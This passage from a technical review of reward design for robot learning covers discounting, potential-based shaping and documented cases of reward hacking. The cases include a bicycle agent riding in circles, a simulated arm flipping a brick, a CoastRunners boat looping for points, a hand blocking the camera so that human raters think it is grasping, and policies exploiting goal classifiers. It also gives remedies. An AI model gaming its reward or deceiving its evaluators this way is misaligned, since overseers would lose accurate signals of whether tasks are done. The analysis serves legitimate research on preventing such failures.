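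*Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, ElSayed-Aly and Feng, 2024) gives a similar example on a grid. An agent has 25 moves to collect an orange flag and a blue flag while avoiding a yellow one, and each of the two flags earns it a reward of 1 when collected. One policy takes the blue flag after 10 moves and runs out of time before it reaches the orange flag. Another takes the orange flag after 16 moves and the blue one 4 moves later. With γ = 0.9, the policy that fails earns 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39, and the policy that completes the task earns 0.9¹⁵ + 0.9¹⁹ ≈ 0.34. The paper's remedy is to raise the reward for stages that the policy does not yet reach. In the example, the second flag's reward goes from 1 to 101, which would raise the return of the complete rollout to about 13.8.

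An end-state reward also cannot distinguish two rollouts that end in the same state, except by how long they took. If the reward is the final progress score, A and B again tie without discounting, but with discounting B gets the higher return because it finishes sooner.

| Reward | γ | A: careful, 100 steps | B: spills, 40 steps | C: stops at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level at every step | 1 | 50.5 | 20.5 | 176 |
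| Level at every step | 0.99 | 26.8 | 15.9 | 74.0 |
| Change at every step | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Change at every step | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Final score, once | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Final score, once | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.12 |

### The semantic trap

Tan and colleagues argue that rewarding the change sets what they call a semantic trap, in which a robot settles into a state with a high score instead of completing the task. Their derivation starts from the discounted return. Each intermediate score Φₜ appears in it twice, with weight γᵗ⁻¹ as the result of one step and with weight −γᵗ as the starting point of the next. Collecting the terms gives

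G = −Φ₀ + (1 − γ)·[Φ₁ + γΦ₂ + … + γᵀ⁻²Φ_(T−1)] + γᵀ⁻¹Φ_T

The bracket is the discounted sum of the levels, so under discounting a reward for change contains a weak level reward, at 1% of full strength when γ = 0.99. If the rollout never ends, the last term shrinks to zero, leaving only the levels and the constant −Φ₀. Tan and colleagues conclude that training encourages the robot to reach a high score quickly and stay there.

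This conclusion needs a qualification because most robot tasks end. If the rollout stops at full progress, the last term is γᵀ⁻¹, which equals what the bracket would contribute if the robot stayed at a score of 1 forever, so the robot loses nothing by finishing. In rollout A, this term supplies 0.37 of the return of 0.63. A robot hovering at 0.9 earns nothing more, but would earn another 0.1, discounted, by going on to the tray. If C had finished at step 11, its return would have risen from 0.86 to 0.95. Finishing as late as step 200 would still have raised it to 0.87.

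So a robot that hovers just below the goal never earns more than one that makes the same approach and then completes the task. Speed is one source of the distortion, as C's lead over A shows.

Risk can also make standing still the best policy. Suppose C's robot is at 0.9 and has an 80% chance of placing the cup on the tray. Otherwise it drops the cup, the score falls to 0, and it cannot recover. Ignoring discounting over this short stretch, the attempt changes its return by 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.9 = −0.1 on average, so the robot does better by standing still. The attempt raises the average return only if it succeeds more than 90% of the time. If the robot were rewarded only for success, with a reward of 1, the average return would be 0.8 for the attempt and 0 for standing still. In this situation Tan and colleagues are right that the reward favours a safe, unfinished state over a risky completion.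 The score correctly falls when the robot drops the cup, so it is not the source of the problem here.

The way the code handles endings can also discourage the robot from finishing. Suppose the training software resets the scene as soon as the robot succeeds, and the reward code compares the last image before the reset with the first one after it. The score then appears to fall from 0.99 to 0 at the finishing step. Completing the task cancels all the reward the robot has earned, so hovering just short of success would be the better policy after all.

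Penalties for inactivity can also favour policies that end the episode early. Kwon and colleagues added a penalty for every move that leaves the agent at the same stage of the flag task. With this penalty, the policy that fetches one flag earned −1.15 and the policy that completes the task earned −1.33. A policy that heads straight for the forbidden yellow flag earned the best return, −0.69, because touching that flag ends the episode after five moves and stops the penalties.

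Tan and colleagues used three real tasks to test how much the reward formula matters. With their full method, which includes potential-based shaping, the robot succeeded 85.0% of the time. Without the shaping, success fell to 41.3%, and they saw the robot reach "good-enough" states and stagnate. This large effect supports their practical advice, but it does not show whether speed, risk or the handling of endings was responsible.

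### A bicycle that went in circles

The best-known case of a progress reward going wrong is much older. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. The agent controlled the handlebars and the rider's lean. While it learned to balance, its only feedback was a penalty when the bicycle fell. According to Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?*, it succeeded after about 500 falls.

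Randløv and Alstrøm at first rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. They report that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point (quoted in Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

On a circle with a radius of 30 metres, the bicycle gets about 60 metres closer to a distant goal on one half of the lap and about 60 metres further away on the other. The reward counts only movement towards the goal, so each lap earns as much as 60 metres of real progress. If the goal is 600 metres away, ten laps earn as much as getting there, and the agent can keep circling. If the reward penalised moving away equally, each lap would total zero before discounting.

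Klassen simplifies the case to a row of positions in which each step has a reward of −1 and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. With a bonus of 3 for every step in the right direction, one step forward and one step back earn 2 − 1 = 1, and the agent can repeat them forever. If the step back also loses 3, the pair totals 2 − 4 = −2, so the agent no longer gains by repeating it. In a football example from the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent rewarded for touching the ball may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of playing the game.

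Robot engineers can recreate this loop without noticing. If they cut off negative rewards at zero, the robot could earn reward by repeatedly pulling a drawer open and pushing it shut. Using the raw output of a model that predicts changes as the reward can also create the loop. In Robo-Dopamine, a move from 0.6 to 0.8 is a hop of +0.5 but the move back is only −0.25, so a robot rewarded with the raw hops would gain 0.25 for each round trip. Tan and colleagues avoid this by converting the hops into a running progress score and then computing the reward from that score.

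### The shaping theorem

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved a theorem about which additions to a reward are safe. Take any task with a base reward R, and add the shaping term

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where the potential Φ gives a number to each state. Every policy that is optimal for R + F is then also optimal for R, and the reverse holds too. Here Φ can be a progress score. The theorem has a second half, which Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, states carefully. Apart from trivial rescaling of the reward, no other term that depends only on a single step preserves the optimal policies in every possible environment. Other additions may be harmless in a particular task, but an engineer would have to show this for that task.

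The proof that shaping is safe uses the telescoping sum again, this time with discounting. Over three steps the shaping terms add up to

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

The terms γΦ₁ and γ²Φ₂ each appear once with a plus and once with a minus. Over T steps, in the same way, the sum is γᵀΦ_T − Φ₀. The robot's actions cannot affect Φ₀, the score at the start. If the task never ends and the potential is bounded, γᵀΦ_T shrinks to zero. If the task does end, setting the potential of every final state to 0 removes the term. Shaping then shifts the return of every policy from a given starting state by the same amount, −Φ₀, so the policy with the highest return stays the same. ∎

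The argument applies to all policies, including poor ones. Klassen points out that near-optimal policies therefore stay near-optimal, which matters because training rarely finds the exact optimum.

The shaping term differs from the plain change by a small charge:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] − (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

With γ = 0.99, each step subtracts 1% of the robot's current score from its reward, so standing still at 0.9 reduces the reward by 0.009 per step. This penalty cancels the weak level reward in the derivation by Tan and colleagues, and so removes the advantage of reaching a high score early and waiting there.

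The proof does not require the score to be accurate. The cancellation works for any sequence of numbers, as long as the score at the end of one step is also the score at the start of the next. An inaccurate score can slow learning, but it does not change which policy is best. Bahrpeyma describes a 2012 result by Devlin and Kudenko that extends the guarantee to scores that change during training, if each step uses the version current at its start for Φ(s) and the version current at its end for Φ(s′).

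A bad potential still does damage in practice, because training on a robot stops long before the robot has explored everything. *Event2Reward* (2026) keeps its reward model fixed during policy training and multiplies the shaping term by a weight to set its strength. The weight does not affect the guarantee, since a multiple of a potential is also a potential. The paper warns that the score has to fall when the robot loses something it had already achieved, because otherwise the shaping term can reward the action that caused the loss. The theorem guarantees that a perfect learner would eventually stop being misled by this reward, but a policy trained for only a few hundred rollouts may still be misled.

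Shaping does offer a better start. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with shaping makes the same updates as one without it whose initial value estimates are higher by Φ. A progress score acts as a first guess at how promising each state is, which experience then corrects. Bahrpeyma cautions that the equivalence holds for learners that store a separate value for each state and action, and does not automatically extend to neural networks.

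The ideal potential is the return the best policy would earn from each state, because it leaves the learner nothing to correct. Klassen shows how a designer might approximate this return on a grid where each move earns a reward of −1 and goes in the intended direction 80% of the time. The distance to the goal divided by 0.8 estimates the number of moves left, and the potential is the negative of that number. The time-left scores of RynnValue and π*0.6 resemble this potential.

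Robo-Dopamine's simulation results are close to what the theorem predicts. Across ten tasks, Tan and colleagues reached about the same success rate with a success-only reward (79.9%) as with shaping (81.0%). Shaping cut the rollouts needed to reach 80% of the final success rate from 560 to 395. On eight real tasks the gap in success was much wider, 68.0% with the success-only reward and 95.2% with shaping, but the success-only comparison used a different learning algorithm, so the reward may explain only part of the gap.

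### Where the rollout ends

The condition on final states is easy to overlook because the code runs without it. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) explains that training usually divides experience into episodes of limited length, which can end in states with any potential. The leftover term γᵀΦ_T then depends on where and when the episode ends, and can change which policy is best.

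In a fourth cup rollout, D, the robot rushes 90% of the way in 10 steps and drops the cup near the tray. The drop ends the rollout, and the score stays at 0.9 because it measures only the distance reached. With a success reward of 1 and shaping that ignores the condition, D keeps a leftover of 0.99¹⁰ × 0.9 ≈ 0.81. The careful rollout A delivers the cup but earns less than D. Its total is 0.74, made up of 0.37 for success, discounted over 100 steps, and a leftover of 0.37.

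Setting the final potential to 0 reverses this. The score was 0.81 just before D's last step, so that step now has a shaping term of 0 − 0.81, which cancels all the reward the robot had earned from progress. D's return is 0 and A's is 0.37. A also loses its accumulated progress of 0.99 on its last step, but it receives the success reward of 1 on the same step.

Some researchers break the condition on purpose. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* keeps nonzero potentials at the end because they can speed up learning, and relies on the rest of its procedure to recover the optimal policy. An engineer without such a procedure should set the final potentials to zero, including for rollouts that stop at a fixed time limit, as C does.

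### The spill stays free

With a success reward of 1, γ = 0.99 and correct shaping, the returns are 0.37 for A, 0.68 for B and 0 for C. The stalled rollout, C, ranks last, as it would with a success reward alone. B still ranks above A because it succeeds sooner and the base reward does not penalize spilling. Without discounting, A and B would tie at 1.

Under the theorem, shaping also preserves any mistakes in the base reward. In Robo-Dopamine, the base reward itself depends on the progress score, because the system counts a task as complete once estimated progress reaches 0.95. A robot that raises the estimate to 0.95 without finishing the task therefore receives the full success reward.

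With correct potential-based shaping, a better progress score would not make the spill count either. Suppose the score drops by 0.5 when B spills and stays 0.5 lower until the end. If the reward is the plain change in score, B's discounted return falls from 0.83 to 0.41, below A's 0.63, and training favours the careful rollout. With correct shaping, B's return remains 0.68, because the shaping terms cancel whatever the score does in between. This cancellation protects training from errors in the score, but it also prevents an accurate score from changing which behaviour is best. An engineer who uses correct shaping and wants spilling to matter has to add a penalty for it to the base reward.

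## Known cases with hand-written rewards and goal detectors

The cup rollouts were invented, but researchers have recorded real cases of robots earning a high reward without doing what the researchers wanted. The bicycle that circled its starting point is an early example. Before general-purpose reward models, the reward was usually a formula written for one task, a distance between two images, or a small network that recognised success. Most of the recorded failures happened in simulation, and few researchers counted how often they happened.

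### Partial credit without the finished task

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another within 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. Random movements almost never produce a stack, so the policy learned nothing when rewarded only for success. The researchers therefore rewarded stages of the task. At each step the policy received 0.125 if the fingers were close to the brick, 0.25 if the brick was at least 3 cm above the table, and 1 if the bricks were stacked. The simulator supplied exact positions, so any fault came from the reward rules rather than from perception errors.

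While designing these rules, Popov and colleagues ran into three failures, which they show on video. In the first, the policy flipped the brick over instead of lifting it. The height rule was meant to detect a grasp, since the brick was assumed to reach that height only in the gripper. But the code measured from the wrong reference point on the brick. Retellings often place this point on the underside, which would fit because flipping the brick raises its underside, but Popov and colleagues do not say where it was.

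In the second failure, the arm picked up the brick and kept holding it, because the grasping reward would stop before the stacking reward began. Suppose 100 steps remain and letting go of the brick takes five steps, which earn no reward. Holding on earns 100 × 0.25 = 25, while a successful stack earns 95 × 1 = 95. If a failed attempt earns nothing, trying to stack earns more on average only if it succeeds more than 26% of the time (25/95), which is rare early in training.

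The third failure was a grasp that made stacking impossible. A bad grip earned the same 0.25 as a good one, so poor execution lowered the reward only when it prevented completion.

The design that worked added a reward that rose from 0.25 to 0.5 as the arm brought the held brick closer to its place on the other brick. Without this reward, and with every attempt starting from the beginning of the task, the arm learned to grasp the brick but not to stack it. Popov and colleagues also found that a reward for success alone was enough when they started attempts at random points along successful rollouts. Their trained policies stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials.

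*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of unexpected behaviour in AI systems, describes a similar case in which an agent was trained on the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. The researchers wanted it to win the race, but the game gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, hitting them repeatedly. It scored 20% more than human players on average, although it kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way. Hitting targets was a measure of progress only for players who were already trying to finish.

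### A gripper that only appeared to hold the object

People can also reward the wrong thing when they judge the robot themselves. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a method in which a person watches two short clips of the robot and picks the one closer to the goal. A model learns a reward that explains these choices, and the policy trains on that reward. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

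The same method failed on a simulated grasping task. The robot put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. As Dharna and colleagues point out, the evaluators saw the scene from a single viewpoint and could not tell this from a real grasp. OpenAI fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene to help people judge depth. It did not report how often this happened.

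As with RynnValue's data filter, the problem was information missing from the images, so the learning algorithm needed no change.

### Distances that follow the arm instead of the object

Some robots choose among predicted outcomes by comparing each predicted camera image with a picture of the finished task. The simplest method compares the images pixel by pixel, which gives large things more weight than small ones.

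In an invented example, a robot arm covers 600 pixels of a 64 × 48 image and a block covers 30. The goal picture shows the block in a new place and no arm. At the start, 660 pixels differ from the goal picture: 600 for the arm, 30 where the block is and 30 where it should be. Pushing the block into place corrects 60 pixels, while pulling the arm out of view corrects 600.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Know Thyself*, measured this effect on a real arm. They gave a Franka arm goal pictures that showed the object in the right place and no robot. With pixel distance, the arm tended to retract to its base, and it pushed the object to within 5 cm of the goal in 0 of 30 trials. The researchers then kept the same prediction model and changed only the cost, which became

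C = λ‖r − r_g‖ + ‖w − w_g‖

Here r is the predicted position of the robot, w is the predicted image with the robot masked out, and r_g and w_g are their values at the goal. The weight λ sets how much the robot's position matters, and can be 0 if the goal picture contains no robot. With this cost, 22 of 30 trials succeeded. In simulation, successes at pushing rose from 0 to 18 out of 20, and at picking and placing from 0 to 8.

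Because only the cost changed, this is strong evidence that pixel distance caused the failures. However, the test put pixel distance at a disadvantage because the goal images left out the robot. Engineers usually include the arm in a plausible final pose. Even then, according to Hu and colleagues, the planner often matches the arm's pose and ignores the objects. They cite *Visual Foresight* (2018) for the finding that the arm frequently dominates the pixel distance. *Vision-Language Model Predictive Control for Manipulation Planning and Trajectory Generation* (2025) describes another version of the problem, in which a robot guided by pixel distance is supposed to carry an object from A to B but usually goes straight to B without it.

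The remedies all focus the measurement on the object. In *Visual Foresight*, the user can mark a point on the object and the place where it should go. *ROLL* (Wang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) removes everything except the objects from the image before comparing it with the goal. This sped up learning in simulation, but the remaining image is empty when the arm hides the object, so *ROLL* also uses a network with a memory of earlier frames to estimate where the hidden object is.

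*Bridging the Human to Robot Dexterity Gap through Object-Oriented Rewards* (2024) trains robots using videos of human hands. It tracks points on the object and rewards the robot for moving them along the same path as in the human video. Comparing whole images instead worked about as well for sliding a piece of paper, which fills much of the picture, but failed for opening a music box, where the camera had to be close and the robot hand looked too different from the human one.

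A reward can be based on the arm's position, without images. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) trained a real robot arm to drape a cloth over a box. As a comparison, they trained one policy with a reward for bringing the gripper closer to its final position. The gripper moved there in a straight line, and the cloth did not drape because draping requires a curved path. This policy also had no camera, but a camera would not have changed which path earned the most reward.

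### Goal detectors that the policy learned to fool

A classifier that recognises success avoids some of these problems. It can learn that the position of the arm doesn't matter and that several arrangements count as finished. In *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning*, Xie, Singh and colleagues (2018) trained a network on many tasks so that it could then learn to recognise a new goal from five pictures. In a simulated navigation test with 45 trials, policies trained with this classifier reached the right object 77.8% of the time, compared with 33.0% for pixel distance.

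The classifier also did better than pixel distance when a simulated gripper had to arrange a string of beads into a given shape. The median error over 30 shapes was 0.27 with the classifier, 0.54 with pixel distance, and 0.16 with a reward based on the true positions of the beads. Xie and colleagues found that, for most of the shapes on which the classifier-trained policies did badly, training had raised the classifier's score, so the policies were exploiting its errors.

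These errors are hard to avoid with a fixed classifier. A robot can produce many scenes that resemble neither the successes nor the failures in the training data, and the classifier may wrongly give some of them a high score.

#### Adding the policy's own states as negatives

Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, proposed a remedy called VICE, which keeps updating the classifier while the policy learns:

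1. The robot tries the task with its current policy.
2. The classifier trains to tell the user's examples of success from the states the robot has just visited.
3. The policy trains on the updated classifier's score, and the cycle repeats.

A simplified calculation shows why this helps. Suppose the classifier is trained on equal numbers of success pictures and pictures from the policy. If a scene makes up a share p of the first group and a share q of the second, the most accurate output for it is p/(p + q). A scene that only looks finished from the camera's angle has p = 0. Before the robot finds it, q is also 0, so the data do not determine the output, which could be 0.99. Once the scene makes up 20% of the policy's pictures, the best output is 0/(0 + 0.2) = 0, and the robot is no longer rewarded for reaching it.

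The robot's real successes also go into the negative group, but the user's examples balance them. If a genuine goal scene makes up 20% of both groups, the classifier's best output for it is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, still well above its output for the false one. VICE's actual classifier has the form D = e^f/(e^f + π), where π is the probability the policy gives the action and f is the output of a network. Separating π from f lets f estimate how likely the task is to be done, whatever the policy currently does.

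Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a fixed classifier whose negative examples came from random movements. In one task, a simulated four-legged robot had to crawl to a goal 3 metres away. On average, the robot ended 2.71 metres from the goal with the fixed classifier and 0.64 metres away with VICE. VICE also did better at pushing an object, with a final distance of 0.09 against 0.25, and by a smaller margin in a maze.

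These distances do not show how much of the improvement came from preventing exploitation. In the crawling and pushing tasks, VICE also beat a reward for true success, which the policy could not exploit. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the classifier's gradual scores, which guide learning before the robot first succeeds. The bead experiment is therefore more direct evidence that policies exploit fixed classifiers.

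#### Asking a person about the best-looking states

VICE needs many examples of success, up to 10,000 in the pushing task. Singh and colleagues reduced this to 80 on a real arm by having a person help during training. At fixed intervals, the system showed the user the state that the classifier had rated most likely to be a success since the last label, and the user labelled it as a success or a failure. They chose the highest-rated state because a policy is rewarded for false successes, and training doesn't push it towards states that the classifier wrongly rejects. A training run lasted 6,200 to 25,000 steps and needed 25 to 75 labels from the user.

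They tested both remedies separately and together, with ten trials per task:

| Visited states as negatives | Questions to a person | Mug pushed onto coaster | Cloth draped over box | Book put on shelf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Yes | No | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| No | Yes | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| Yes | Yes | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Either remedy was enough for the cloth, but the mug and the book needed both for reliable success. Training took between 90 minutes and 4 hours.

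Updating the classifier can also make it too good at telling the robot's states from successful ones. Early in training, the robot's states look nothing like success, so the classifier can reject all of them with near certainty. *Self-Improving Robots* (2023) uses the reward −log(1 − C), where C is the classifier's output. If C rises from 0.001 to 0.002, the reward rises by only 0.001, which gives the policy almost no signal to learn from. The classifier therefore needs regularisation, which limits how sharply it separates the robot's states from successful ones. Singh and colleagues regularised theirs by training it on blends of two images, with the labels blended to match.

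Neither remedy teaches the classifier about execution quality, because the examples of success show only the finished scene.

### Odd gaits and unnatural hand movements

Walking robots have found strange ways to move forward. In a standard simulated task, a humanoid has to walk forward as fast as possible, and the attempt ends if its torso drops below a set height. Dharna and colleagues describe a team that removed this limit and searched for gaits that differed in how long each foot touched the ground. The humanoid fell over at once and slid along on its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air. Its feet almost never touched the ground. In earlier work, a six-legged robot flipped onto its back and moved quickly without using its feet.

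Both results show how much the height limit contributed, although they came from searches for varied movement and so are not failures of a progress reward. Engineers use the limit mainly to save computing time and make learning easier, but it also rules out unwanted ways of moving forward.

*Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (2017) reports that simulated robot hands trained by reinforcement learning alone moved unnaturally. It does not measure how unnatural the movements were, and notes that an intuition about good movement is hard to turn into a formula. The paper instead adds demonstrations, which can show good movement without needing a formula for it.

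### Damage on the way to the goal

The best-known example of damage is a thought experiment from a 2016 paper on AI safety problems, in which Dario Amodei and colleagues describe a robot that has to move a box across a room and knocks over a vase of water in its path. If the reward depends only on the box, breaking the vase doesn't reduce it, and going around the vase takes longer. Fu and colleagues mention another hypothetical example, from a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in which a vacuum cleaner is rewarded for picking up dirt, so it repeatedly dumps the dirt out and picks it up again.

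A reward that is right about the box but leaves out the vase may not be safe. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a surrogate reward as unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected return of the true reward. A surrogate that leaves terms out usually doesn't meet this definition. If robots can follow any policy, including randomised ones, a surrogate is unhackable only in trivial cases, such as when one of the two rewards is constant. The result concerns what can happen across all possible policies, and does not predict how often a trained robot will break something.

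The experiments above cannot supply that figure either. They measured success or the distance to a goal, and none of them counted damage.

### Which failures recur

| What misled the learner | Surrogate reward | What happened | How researchers noticed | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial credit | Points for stages of stacking (Popov and colleagues) | Simulated arm flipped the brick, or held it without stacking | Watched the behaviour | Finer rewards between stages; starts partway through the task |
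| Appearance to a viewer | Human choices between clips (OpenAI) | Simulated hand only appeared to grasp | Watched the behaviour | Visual cues for depth |
| Arm dominates the image | Pixel distance to a goal picture (Hu and colleagues) | Real arm retracted; 0 of 30 pushes succeeded | Measured the object's position | Separate costs for robot and scene |
| Gripper stands in for the object | Gripper's distance to its final position (Singh and colleagues) | Real arm reached the position without draping the cloth | Checked the cloth | Classifier trained on images of success |
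| Errors in a goal detector | Score of a fixed classifier (Xie and colleagues) | Simulated gripper raised the score but made the wrong shape | Compared the score with true positions | Visited states as negatives; questions to a person (Fu and colleagues; Singh and colleagues) |
| Damage left out of the reward | Position of a box | Robot knocks over a vase | Thought experiment | Include the damage in the reward |

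The most common problem is a distance measure that tracks the arm's position instead of the object's. Several groups describe it independently, and Hu and colleagues measured it on a real robot. The count is biased because many of these papers proposed a fix and so had a reason to document the problem.

In every observed case in the table, the robot failed to finish the task, so anyone who checked the result could find the fault. A robot that finishes the task with rough handling would pass the same check, which may be why the early record contains few cases of poor execution.

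## Testing the score against human judgement

The usual check on a progress score, value-order correlation (VOC), can also miss rough handling. VOC is the correlation between a model's scores and the time order of the frames in successful videos, and it equals 1 if the score rises from each frame to the next. In the bowl demonstration, a score that rises steadily through the collision with the shelf has a VOC of 1.

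Tian and colleagues compared three reward models with the judgements of people who had evaluated real robots. They concluded that the models over-reward clumsy and unsafe behaviour, and that the gap between the models' scores and human judgements widens as tasks get more complex. Their figures clearly show that the two often differ, but the reason is harder to establish.

### How people scored the robots

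The judgements come from RoboArena, a network of universities that test robot policies on real arms. Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, describe the procedure. All sites use a Franka arm with a gripper, a camera on the wrist and at least one camera beside the robot. An evaluator arranges some objects, writes an instruction, and runs two policies one after the other from closely matched starting positions, without knowing which policies they are. Each rollout ends when the robot completes the task or the time runs out. The evaluator then provides

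- a score from 0 to 100 for each rollout, proportional to the most progress the robot made;
- a preference for one of the two rollouts;
- a written reason for the preference.

In the network's first study, evaluators at seven institutions made 612 such comparisons. They also scored five more policies on each task, which brought the total to 4,284 rollouts.

Tian and colleagues used 723 tasks from RoboArena, with two to six rollouts each. They sorted the tasks into seven categories, ranked from simple to complex: pick and place (427 tasks), push or pull (32), open or close (72), stack (47), reorient (68), pour (30) and tool use such as wiping a whiteboard (47).

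They tested three of the models described earlier. They trained ReWiND on the Open X-Embodiment demonstrations. They ran GVL, which shuffles a video's frames, on GPT-5 because it did better than the original Gemini model. They used the 8-billion-parameter version of Robo-Dopamine without adapting it to the tasks. For its goal picture, they gave it the last frame of a successful rollout, and they left that rollout out of the test.

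The prompt for GVL covered safety as well as task completion. It instructed GPT-5 to act as a safety-aware evaluator and to give a low score when the robot approached undesired actions, and it allowed a score of 0 for a clear safety violation. It also instructed the model to judge each frame independently, which may have made collisions harder to notice, since a frame taken just after a collision can look normal.

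### Preference ordering accuracy

For each rollout, Tian and colleagues added up the model's scores over all steps. They then checked whether the totals put the rollouts in the same order as the human scores. The measure is preference ordering accuracy:

A = 1 − Σ_c |P_c|·D_c / Σ_c |P_c|

Here c is a task, P_c is the set of rollout pairs to which the evaluator gave different scores, |P_c| is the number of those pairs, and D_c is the share of them that the model puts in the wrong order. A is the share of all comparable pairs that the model orders correctly. Random guessing gives 0.5.

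Suppose an evaluator scores the three cup rollouts, giving 100 to the careful rollout A, 90 to C, which stops just short of the tray, and 80 to B, which spills. The model is the progress score from the cup example, with totals of 50.5 for A, 176 for C and 20.5 for B.

| Pair | Evaluator prefers | Model prefers | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | A | Yes |
| A and C | A | C | No |
| B and C | C | C | Yes |

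The model orders one of the three pairs incorrectly, so D_c = 1/3 and the accuracy is 0.67. If a second task has two rollouts and the model orders them correctly, the accuracy over both tasks is 1 − (3 × 1/3 + 1 × 0)/(3 + 1) = 0.75. Tasks with many rollouts count for much more, because six rollouts form up to 15 pairs and two form only one.

### Results and the "getting there" diagnosis

The three models ordered 72% to 77% of the pairs correctly on picking and placing. Their accuracy fell to the low to mid 60s on reorienting objects and pouring, and to between 52% and 62% on tool use, which is not far from guessing.

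In one video, which Tian and colleagues recorded on their own robot, the instruction was to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without colliding with the bowl. The robot lifted the lid and moved it towards the table, but knocked it into the bowl on the way. All three models still gave high scores, which kept rising during the collision. The instruction explicitly ruled out this collision, so penalising it did not require inferring an unstated preference.

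In the other video, from RoboArena, the robot had to pour nuts from a red cup onto a plate, and some missed the plate. The scores from GVL and ReWiND kept rising during the spill.

Tian and colleagues suggest a different cause for each model:

- **ReWiND** learns about failure from altered recordings of successes. These cannot reproduce the failures that arise when a policy reacts to the results of its own actions.
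- **GVL** takes its standards from the general training of the VLM, in which safety and quality failures of robots are rare. No user has calibrated it.
- **Robo-Dopamine** learns from progress or end-state surrogates. These favour behaviours that are "getting there" and overlook "the fine-grained quality of the execution or the safety properties of the behavior".

The comparison does not test these explanations separately, because the models also differ in size, training data and inputs. The explanation for Robo-Dopamine could also apply to ReWiND, which learns elapsed time, and GVL, which estimates completion. Tian and colleagues did find that showing GVL real failures improved its ranking, which fits their view that the models lack such examples.

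Their position paper aims to persuade developers to collect and release more "bad" robot data, and they chose the two videos to illustrate the problem. The claim that the models over-reward bad behaviour depends heavily on such videos. Preference ordering accuracy cannot establish it, because doubling all of a model's scores would not change its accuracy.

The decline from picking and placing to tool use could also have other explanations. Atreya and colleagues found that policies succeeded more often when they moved objects directly than when they had to use tools. With tools, they often made only part of the movement or froze. When both rollouts fail, an evaluator might score them 10 and 20, which makes them hard to order, but this pair counts as much as one scored 0 and 100.

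Chance could also affect the results in the smaller categories. If each of the 47 tool-use tasks supplied one pair, guessing would have a standard error of about 0.07. A result of 0.52 would then be indistinguishable from chance, and 0.62 would be only weak evidence of skill. More rollouts per task reduce this error, but by less than the number of pairs suggests, because pairs from the same task share rollouts.

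### The human scores also measure progress

RoboArena's instructions define the human score as the most progress the robot made. The accuracy figures therefore mainly measure whether a model and a person agree on how far the robot got. A robot that bumps a bowl and then finishes the task can still get 100 under that definition, although an evaluator may choose to mark it down.

Atreya and colleagues report that evaluators regularly gave two rollouts the same score but still clearly preferred one. In one comparison, both robots moved a computer mouse to the right place, but one succeeded on the first try while the other dropped the mouse on the way and picked it up again. In another, both robots put a cup on the table, then one returned to its starting pose while the other kept grabbing the cup.

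Pairs with equal scores are the cleanest test of execution quality, because the robots got equally far. Preference ordering accuracy excludes these pairs. It also ignores the evaluator's stated preference when that preference contradicts the scores. The preference and the scores disagreed in 11% of RoboArena's comparisons, counting ties in the scores.

In the other 89%, evaluators preferred the rollout with more progress, which is some evidence in favour of progress scores. The policies of 2025 often failed, and evaluators seem to have judged most comparisons by how far each robot got. Execution quality should matter more as policies improve and evaluators more often compare two rollouts that both complete the task.

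The data also probably contain few dangerous rollouts. Before a new policy joins RoboArena, a trained evaluator tries it on several tasks, ready to intervene if it might damage the robot, and only policies that pass go to the other sites. This screening is sensible, but it means the 723 tasks provide little evidence of how reward models score serious hazards.

### What summing the scores does

Adding up the scores can itself favour the wrong rollout, as a level reward does, because time spent at high progress adds to the total. RoboArena's procedure makes this more likely because it stops a successful rollout at completion, while an unfinished one can run until the time limit.

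Suppose the evaluator in the cup example overlooks the spill and gives 100 to A, 100 to B and 90 to C. The pair A and B is excluded as a tie. The summed scores rank C above A and B, so the accuracy is 0. If the test used the final progress scores of 1, 1 and 0.9 instead, the accuracy would be 1. The model measures distance perfectly in both cases, and the only difference is whether its scores are summed. Scoring the same number of frames from every video, which turns the sum into an average, would still rank C first, with an average of 0.88 compared with about 0.51 for the others.

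This is an inference from the formula. Tian and colleagues do not report accuracy with final scores, so the size of the effect in their data is unknown. Some of the disagreement they attribute to the reward models may come from the summing. The summing cannot explain why the scores in the videos rose while the robot was making a mistake.

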